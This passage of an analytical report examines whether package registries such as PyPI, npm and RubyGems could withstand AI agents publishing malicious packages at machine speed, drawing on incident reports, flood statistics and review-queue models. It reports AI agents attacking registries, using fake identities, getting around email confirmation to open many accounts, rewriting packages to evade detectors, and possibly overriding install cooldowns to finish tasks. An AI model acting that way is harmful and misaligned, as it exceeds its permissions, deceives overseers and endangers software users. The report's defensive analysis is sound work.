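The "oai" in the package names is weak evidence of an agent, since anyone can put it there, perhaps to shift the blame. The AI-written code is also weak evidence, because a person could have published the packages with an ordinary script. The resemblance to the wiki activity is harder to explain away, since the agents went after similar files in similar ways. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary on the report, Willison (2026) also finds this the most convincing point. Willison notes that a comment in one package described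 it as a malicious crawler for documents from Southwark, one of the three councils. A criminal would have little reason to write that comment.

OpenAI agents probably published the RubyGems packages, but the evidence is weaker than for mlflow-ui, where the model's developer has released the transcript. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the tasks were benign. However, a benign task can still lead an agent to attack something, as in the PyPI case, where the task was a test. A day later, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) described the company as still investigating.

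Most of the packages may not be malicious in the sense of harming whoever installs them. A package of council meeting schedules, for example, would only take up disk space. RubyGems removed over 500 as malicious, about a quarter of the number that Kitts and colleagues give. The registry may have removed others as spam, or it may have counted repeated uploads differently from Kitts and colleagues.

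The greater harm was to the registry. Staff spent hours dealing with the flood, and honest newcomers couldn't open accounts for the four days that registration was closed. Kitts and colleagues found five more packages from the agents in late May and 83 on 18 June, after sign-ups had reopened.

RubyGems raised the alarm on 12 May, a week after the first package in the series and within about a day of the flood. No one publicly linked the packages to OpenAI for another four months. Willison points out that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs or had found it and not told RubyGems. In both the RubyGems and PyPI cases, the registry could block packages without knowing who had published them, but finding the source and stopping it from trying again depended on records that only the AI developer held.

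### Attacks through code repositories

Agents have also put malicious code on GitHub. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one such incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, unlike in the PyPI case. The model used fake identities to submit malicious code, and Anthropic judged its behaviour to be severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). In the mlflow-ui incident, by contrast, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

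Sharma describes an earlier case from February, in which an AI-powered bot called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for weaknesses in their automated build pipelines. It compromised at least five major projects and took over one repository completely. Sharma calls the attack fully autonomous, though someone presumably started the bot.

Neither incident counts as publishing to a registry. But malicious code in a repository can reach a registry through the project's own pipeline, as it did with keyv in the ChainDrop attack. An agent that gets code into a repository with such a pipeline wouldn't need a registry account, which Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions to obtain.

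## Could the present system cope with publishing at machine speed?

An agent that can publish one malicious package can presumably publish thousands. The worry about this rests on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents can open registry accounts and publish packages without a person's help.
2. They could publish far more malicious packages than attackers do now.
3. Their packages would differ from one another, so recognising one would not help anyone find the next.
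4. Human review does not grow with the number of uploads.
5. Malicious packages would therefore stay available for longer.

The argument depends on all four premises. If agents published ten thousand copies of one package, for example, registry staff could delete them all with a single decision, so it wouldn't matter how slowly they read.

### Opening accounts without people

Mythos 5 has already opened an account on PyPI and published a package there, mlflow-ui, and OpenAI's agents have probably opened accounts and published packages on RubyGems. The agents faced very different obstacles on the two registries. Mythos 5 spent most of some 1,300 actions trying to get a PyPI account. On RubyGems, Kitts and colleagues report, the agents got around the email confirmation step and opened a large number of accounts.

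Mend, which sells security software, reports thousands of accounts and tens of thousands of packages in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. Kitts and colleagues worked from the uploaded packages themselves and counted just over 2,000. Their figure fits better with the roughly 500 packages that RubyGems removed as malicious.

People started both systems, and Anthropic had switched off its usual filters for the test. A criminal would need a model that would help. But OpenAI describes its agents' tasks as benign, so a model trained to refuse malicious requests might not have refused those tasks.

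A better objection is that attackers don't need agents to publish automatically, since ordinary scripts have been doing it for years. But agents are more persistent. A script stops working when a registry changes its sign-up form, while Mythos 5 kept looking for another way in. Requiring two-factor authentication doesn't help much, because it protects accounts from theft, and attackers who flood a registry use their own accounts. According to PyPI, all its users have needed two-factor authentication since 1 January 2024, and a flood of malicious packages arrived less than three months later.

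### The floods so far

At 02:16 UTC on 28 March 2024, PyPI stopped accepting new users and new projects because somebody was uploading malware in bulk. It lifted the suspension at 12:56, 10 hours and 40 minutes later, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the packages imitated the names of popular ones and tried to steal cryptocurrency wallets, browser data and passwords. PyPI's notice did not give the number of malicious packages.

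PyPI had also suspended new projects and user sign-ups on 20 May 2023, saying that the volume of malicious users and projects had "outpaced our ability to respond to it in a timely fashion", partly because several administrators were on leave (TechRadar's *PyPl suspends new projects and user sign-ups following flood of malware*).

The largest flood of packages hit npm, and most of it wasn't malware in the usual sense. The packages were published to collect tokens from tea.xyz, a scheme that rewards open source developers with cryptocurrency. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* acknowledges that they contained no overtly malicious code. Their publishers listed them as dependencies of one another, which made them seem important under the reward scheme.

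Researchers called the campaign a worm and named it IndonesianFoods because its package names combined Indonesian first names with dishes. It stole no credentials, so it was not a worm in the same sense as ChainDrop or Shai-Hulud. The script inside each package ran only when somebody started it by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“IndonesianFoods” npm Worm Publishes 44,000 Malicious Packages*. It then published new packages in an endless loop.

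Package counts rose quickly in November 2025 as more people looked. Infosecurity Magazine's headline gave 44,000. OpenSourceMalware's *IndonesianFoods Worm Publishes 86,000+ Malicious NPM Packages* reported at least 86,583 from 60 accounts. Sonatype's *Unprecedented Automation* reported more than 100,000, and AWS reported more than 150,000.

Even the larger counts may be too low. OpenSourceMalware lists nine accounts with exactly 5,250 packages each. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so either npm limits how many packages an account can hold or the counting tool stops at that number.

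The campaign had been running for more than two years by then, and Sonatype had already reported 15,000 of its packages in April 2024. The long delay is weak evidence of how npm would handle a flood of credential stealers, because users have no reason to complain about junk packages that don't harm them.

The table lists these floods with three others. AWS reported the December 2025 flood of packages with names beginning "elf-", which were built to steal credentials. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes the August 2026 flood.

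| Date | Registry | Packages | Purpose | What the registry switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PyPI | No official count | Malware | New users and new projects, over a weekend |
| March 2024 | PyPI | No official count | Stealing passwords and cryptocurrency | New users and new projects, for 10 h 40 min |
| November 2025 | npm | Over 150,000 | Token farming | No halt reported |
| December 2025 | npm | Nearly 1,000 in a week | Stealing credentials | No halt reported |
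| May 2026 | RubyGems | Over 2,000 in two days | Mostly looking up web pages, with some attacks | New users, for four days |
| August 2026 | npm | Nearly 800 in 48 hours | Remote control and data theft | No halt reported |

When flooded with packages, the community-run registries suspended new registrations, but npm, which a large company owns, apparently did not. The only flood to reach 100,000 packages was spam. Floods that could harm the people who installed the packages have numbered in the hundreds or low thousands.

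SecurityWeek reported that RubyGems kept sign-ups closed until it could tighten its limits on creating accounts and put a filter in front of the site. Such a halt works against newly created malicious packages, but it doesn't stop hijacked releases, because their publishers already have accounts. It also turns away honest newcomers. PyPI now receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a halt as long as the one in 2024 would delay more than 300 of them.

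### Could agents publish more than attackers do now?

AI could clearly publish packages faster than npm's attackers do now, but so could a short script. The IndonesianFoods script, which used no AI, published a package every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day. GitHub says npm receives hundreds of malicious packages a day, so one copy of the script could publish many times more than all of npm's attackers combined.

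Since speed doesn't hold attackers back, a shortage of victims most likely does. Most malicious packages get few downloads, and Eriksen's experiment suggests that only a few unregistered names attract many. An attacker who has taken those names gains little from publishing under ten thousand others. The token farmers had a reason to keep publishing because their scheme paid for volume, but a credential thief profits only when somebody installs a package.

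A tenfold increase in packages would therefore be much less alarming than a tenfold increase in victims. This objection would be stronger if the supply of good names were fixed, but AI may be enlarging it. According to Loupia, the packages in the August 2026 flood had plausible names of the kind an AI assistant might invent. If coding assistants suggest a name, it becomes worth registering even if no person would type it.

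Those packages also ran their code when a program loaded them, without an install script, so npm's new default against install scripts would not have stopped them. Loupia's article appeared on 8 August, eleven days after GitHub announced that it would scan npm packages before publication. If the uploads came after the announcement, the scan missed hundreds of malicious packages within two days.

Harmless uploads matter too, because scanners have to check them. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) found in *Open Source, Open Threats?* that the number of packages across eight package managers grew by about 25% a year. At that rate, daily uploads would take about ten years to rise tenfold, though AI-written code may have sped up the growth. A spammer could cause the same rise in a day. PyPI averaged about 4,200 releases a day in 2025, and three copies of a script as fast as the npm one would bring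 that to about 41,000.

### Would the packages differ from one another?

Packages published in bulk have so far resembled one another. In the March 2024 flood, every package had the same version number and the same malicious code, under names that a program had apparently generated (CISO2CISO). The AI agents on RubyGems could have invented an unrelated name for each package, but many of their names fit a pattern, such as "oaifx" followed by seven digits.

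Smaller attacks are also repetitive. *One Detector Fits All* sorted the 92 malicious packages its scanner caught on PyPI into 22 campaigns, with the same or almost the same code within each campaign. The campaigns averaged about four packages, usually uploaded within days of each other. Zhou and colleagues grouped 6,320 packages, with an average of 54 per group.

A reviewer has to make only one real decision per group of such packages. If every package were different, the reviewer would have to make about four times as many decisions for the PyPI sample and more than fifty times as many for the other sample. These ratios roughly measure how much work attackers' repetition saves defenders.

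Registries already use it. After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, npm blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm, according to GitHub. Snyk's *Automated Package-Publication Incident IndonesianFoods in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) urges registries to look for bulk uploads and reused templates. Neither measure would catch packages that a language model wrote afresh each time and published from separate accounts.

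There is some reason to expect such packages, because a language model can easily rewrite each copy of a program. In laboratory tests in *One Detector Fits All*, disguising packages cut the best model's detection rate by about three quarters.

The same experiment suggests that variety helps the attacker only up to a point, because training the detector on disguised examples restored most of its lost performance. Scanners that check what a package does would also be harder to fool, since a rewritten credential stealer still has to send the credentials somewhere.

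The record is also biased towards floods whose packages have something in common, because that is how researchers recognise a flood. A small flood of packages with nothing in common could already have happened and been mistaken for unrelated attacks. A large one would be hard to miss, because scanners would suddenly report many more packages that nobody could connect.

### What happens to human review

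The halts at PyPI and RubyGems are direct evidence that a flood can exceed what a small staff can handle. Reviewing packages can be dangerous as well as slow. Some of the RubyGems packages carried code meant to steal data from the registry staff's systems, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*. During the RubyGems attack, the TanStack worm was spreading to more than 400 npm packages. The two attacks were unrelated and each registry has its own staff, but many of the same security companies watch both registries.

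The table shows how much extra work more uploads would create. It starts from the PyPI trial in *One Detector Fits All* and assumes that the scanner's error rates stay the same as uploads grow and that each alarm takes one minute to review.

| Uploads | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 2.48 | 2.18 | 53% | 33 minutes |
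| Ten times the harmless packages | 2.48 | about 22 | 10% | 2 h 50 min |
| Ten times the malicious packages | about 25 | 2.18 | 92% | 3 h 10 min |
| Ten times both | about 25 | about 22 | 53% | 5 h 25 min |

With ten times as many harmless packages, nine alarms in ten would be false. If the operator then raised the threshold to the strictest setting in the study, false alarms would fall from about 22 to 9.5 a day and precision would rise to 18%, but the scanner would catch 36% of malicious packages instead of 43%.

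A flood of malware would make the scanner look more accurate, because nearly all its alarms would be correct. But reviewers would still have to confirm them.

Five and a half hours a week is far more than the 20 minutes that one administrator was willing to give in 2022, but it is less than a day's work for an employee, and PyPI has since hired a safety engineer. At a hundred times the volume, the workload would be 54 hours a week. Somewhere between those two workloads, PyPI would have to hire more people or stop checking every alarm by hand.

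Averages hide the other problem with human review, which is that delays grow much faster than the workload. Suppose that a registry's staff can handle 100 reports a day, that reports arrive at random, and that some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from a report's arrival to a decision, in days, is:

mean time = 1 ÷ (reports the staff can handle per day − reports that arrive per day)

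| Reports a day | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes |
| 90 | 2.4 hours |
| 99 | 24 hours |
| 100 or more | Keeps growing |

Going from 50 reports a day to 90 makes a report take five times as long to handle, and going from 90 to 99 makes it take ten times as long again. At 150 a day, the backlog grows by 50 reports every day, and after six days a new report would wait three days.

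In normal weeks, PyPI is far from this point. It processed just over 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or five to six a day. Its delays don't seem to come from a queue, either. PyPI handled 66% of reports within four hours. At that rate, the simple model predicts that staff would have finished practically all of them within a day, but the real figure was 92%. The slow ones were probably hard cases, or arrived when nobody was at work. A flood is different because the reports arrive within hours, long before a registry can find more staff.

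The model also assumes that staff take reports in order. Real staff would deal with a hijacked release getting thousands of installs an hour before a queue of spam, as long as they could tell the reports apart. The packages that wait longest in a flood would probably be new and obscure ones, which have few victims. Sonatype warns that other attackers could use a spam flood to slip something in unnoticed, although it saw no evidence that anyone had. An attacker who tried this could generate the spam with a simple script and take care over only the few packages meant to go unnoticed.

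### Reviewing 150,000 packages

The npm flood partly contradicts the claim that review can't keep up. AWS flagged thousands of packages by 7 November 2025, contacted OpenSSF the next day and then submitted packages until 12 November. Each received an entry in OpenSSF's database of malicious packages in 30 minutes on average. The total was 150,000 packages in about five days, or 21 a minute, which is faster than any group of people could have read them. AWS's researchers had checked the pattern, and programs did the remaining work.

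This worked because the packages were so alike. It depended on the third premise being false.

It also shifted work onto other people. Sonatype recorded 72,000 new advisories linked to the campaign in a single day, and one of its researchers said the attack had overwhelmed several security data systems, according to Daily Security Review's *IndonesianFoods Worm Overwhelms npm With 100,000 Auto-Generated Packages*. For comparison, OSV's entire list of malicious npm packages had about 214,000 entries half a year later. The advisories alone did not end the campaign. On 14 November a Sonatype executive put the total at 153,000 and still rising, according to Briefly's *Worm flooding npm registry with token stealers still isn't under control*.

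Agents could also swamp reviewers with reports. The news site Axios, which is unrelated to the package of that name, described in March 2026 how volunteers who maintain open source software were getting large numbers of poor AI-generated submissions. One project that receives security reports through HackerOne stopped paying for them to discourage automated ones (Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026)). AI models are also finding more real flaws, so maintainers can't ignore the machine-written reports.

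Those reports are about accidental flaws in code, and nobody seems to have documented a similar flood of malware reports to a registry. Fake users couldn't trigger PyPI's automatic quarantine by themselves, but staff would still have to read their reports.

### Limits on accounts and uploads

A registry can accept packages more slowly than a machine produces them. The 60 accounts in OpenSourceMalware's list published 86,583 packages, and a single copy of the script could have published that many in a week. Under a hypothetical npm limit of 20 new packages a day per account, the same accounts would have needed 72 days. Only about 2,050 of npm's 30,600 daily releases introduce new package names, so a limit on new names would affect few honest publishers.

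Such a limit only works if accounts are hard to get. Three thousand accounts with 20 packages each could still upload 60,000 a day, twice what npm normally receives in total. This is why RubyGems tightened account creation before it reopened sign-ups. It is unclear how well that worked. On 18 June, a month after sign-ups resumed, Kitts and colleagues found another 83 packages from the same agents. That is far fewer than 2,000, but it shows that the agents could still publish.

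Limits on new versions of existing packages are harder to set. Worms would hit such limits, since the hijacked @antv account published 639 malicious versions in an hour. But large projects often release dozens of packages together, and a strict limit would block those releases too. The attackers who compromised TanStack published only 84 versions in six minutes, and a large legitimate release might look similar.

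Stricter checks on who may open an account would slow agents down more than a cap on uploads would. They would also keep out some people, such as those who can't or won't prove their identity, and registries have so much software in large part because they are open.

### Scanning gets faster too

Defenders have AI too. AWS says that it began responding to Shai-Hulud within seven minutes of the first affected packages being published, and that its automated systems found and reported the "elf-" packages.

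Careful scanning with language models may also be affordable at much higher volumes. A CHASE analysis takes a median of four and a half minutes, but Toda and Mori ran ten at a time on one data-centre processor, which works out to about 3,200 packages a day. At that rate, ten times PyPI's 2025 volume would need about 13 processors, and ten times npm's would need about 96. GitHub could pay for that, and PyPI might find a sponsor. A fast scanner that filtered out the obviously harmless packages first would greatly reduce the number of processors needed.

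However, defenders also have to examine the harmless releases, which on PyPI outnumber malicious ones by more than 400 to one, while attackers only have to write their own packages. But defenders can share results, and a single alarm from any of a dozen scanners may be enough to stop a package.

Deciding whether to act on an alarm has often been the slowest step, and faster scanning doesn't shorten it. PyPI's automatic quarantine removes this wait when trusted reporters agree, as it apparently did within 18 minutes for mlflow-ui. GitHub's scan before publication goes further, because a package can't infect anyone while it awaits a decision. If uploads to npm rose tenfold, honest publishers would probably wait longer, but exposure windows would change much less.

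Cooldowns give everyone else more time to find and remove malicious packages. A project using Dependabot's three-day wait is equally protected whether npm removes a malicious update after ten minutes or two days. In the queue example with 150 reports a day, the same project would be safe for about the first six days of the flood. Cooldowns would be less useful against a lasting rise in volume, because the delay from the backlog would eventually exceed any fixed wait.

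### When the installer is an agent too

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf, install packages without being asked to install each one. The security company Bloom studied millions of agents at dozens of organisations and found that each installs between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day, according to Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026). A typical computer runs three agents, which together install about 70 packages a month, plus those packages' own dependencies.

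Bloom's figure for developers' machines is up to 350 installs a month, which is hard to reconstruct. Five agents at the highest daily rate would install about 180 a month, and Bloom's figure of two to three direct installs a day for these machines gives only 60 to 90. Some developers may run many more than five agents, or the 350 may count something else. Bloom sells protection against this sort of risk, so 70 is the safer number.

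Agents probably change little for hijacked releases, because build servers already install new versions almost at once. The axios attack had its first known victim within two minutes, which left scanners and reviewers little time to act.

Agents could matter for newly created malicious packages, which depend on somebody's mistake. Such mistakes used to be rare and hard to predict. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that an agent asks for a package that doesn't exist once in 10,000 installs. A company with 10,000 computers at 70 agent installs each would make 70 such requests a month, more than two a day. If models tend to invent the same names repeatedly, an attacker who registered one of them could have a first victim within hours instead of weeks. Both figures could be far off, and neither Bloom nor Loupia measured how often agents ask for unregistered names.

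An agent can be easier to protect than a person, though. It uses the same installers, so cooldowns and company firewalls apply to it, and a company can allow it to install only from an approved list. Bloom reported blocking a customer's agent that was about to install a package exposed to a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. The flaw affected more than 1,500 packages, and GitHub fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. But users of npm and pip can override a cooldown for a single command, and an agent may do the same to finish its task if its permissions allow it.

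### Which premises the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that agents can open accounts and publish packages on their own. One case is certain and another is likely, though neither involved a criminal. There is also good evidence that human review doesn't grow with volume, since PyPI halted sign-ups twice and RubyGems once. But registries now leave fewer decisions to people than in 2023, and npm has gone furthest in this.

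A simple script can already publish far more packages than attackers do now, so agents' ability to do the same matters less than it seems. More packages bring few extra victims unless coding agents start installing package names that people never would. There are signs that attackers are counting on this, but no measurements of whether it works.

The conclusion depends most on the claim that the packages would all differ, which is also the claim with the least evidence. Every flood on record had obvious common features, including the one that AI agents probably published. Without that repetition, nobody could have listed 150,000 packages in five days. The laboratory results show that variety would hurt detection, and no technical obstacle stops an attacker from trying it.

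If packages were published at machine speed, exposure windows would probably lengthen first for obscure new packages on registries that publish before they check, such as PyPI and RubyGems. Hijacked releases of popular packages would be less affected, since staff would deal with them first. The floods on PyPI and RubyGems had a different effect, as staff closed the registries to newcomers to stop the packages coming in.
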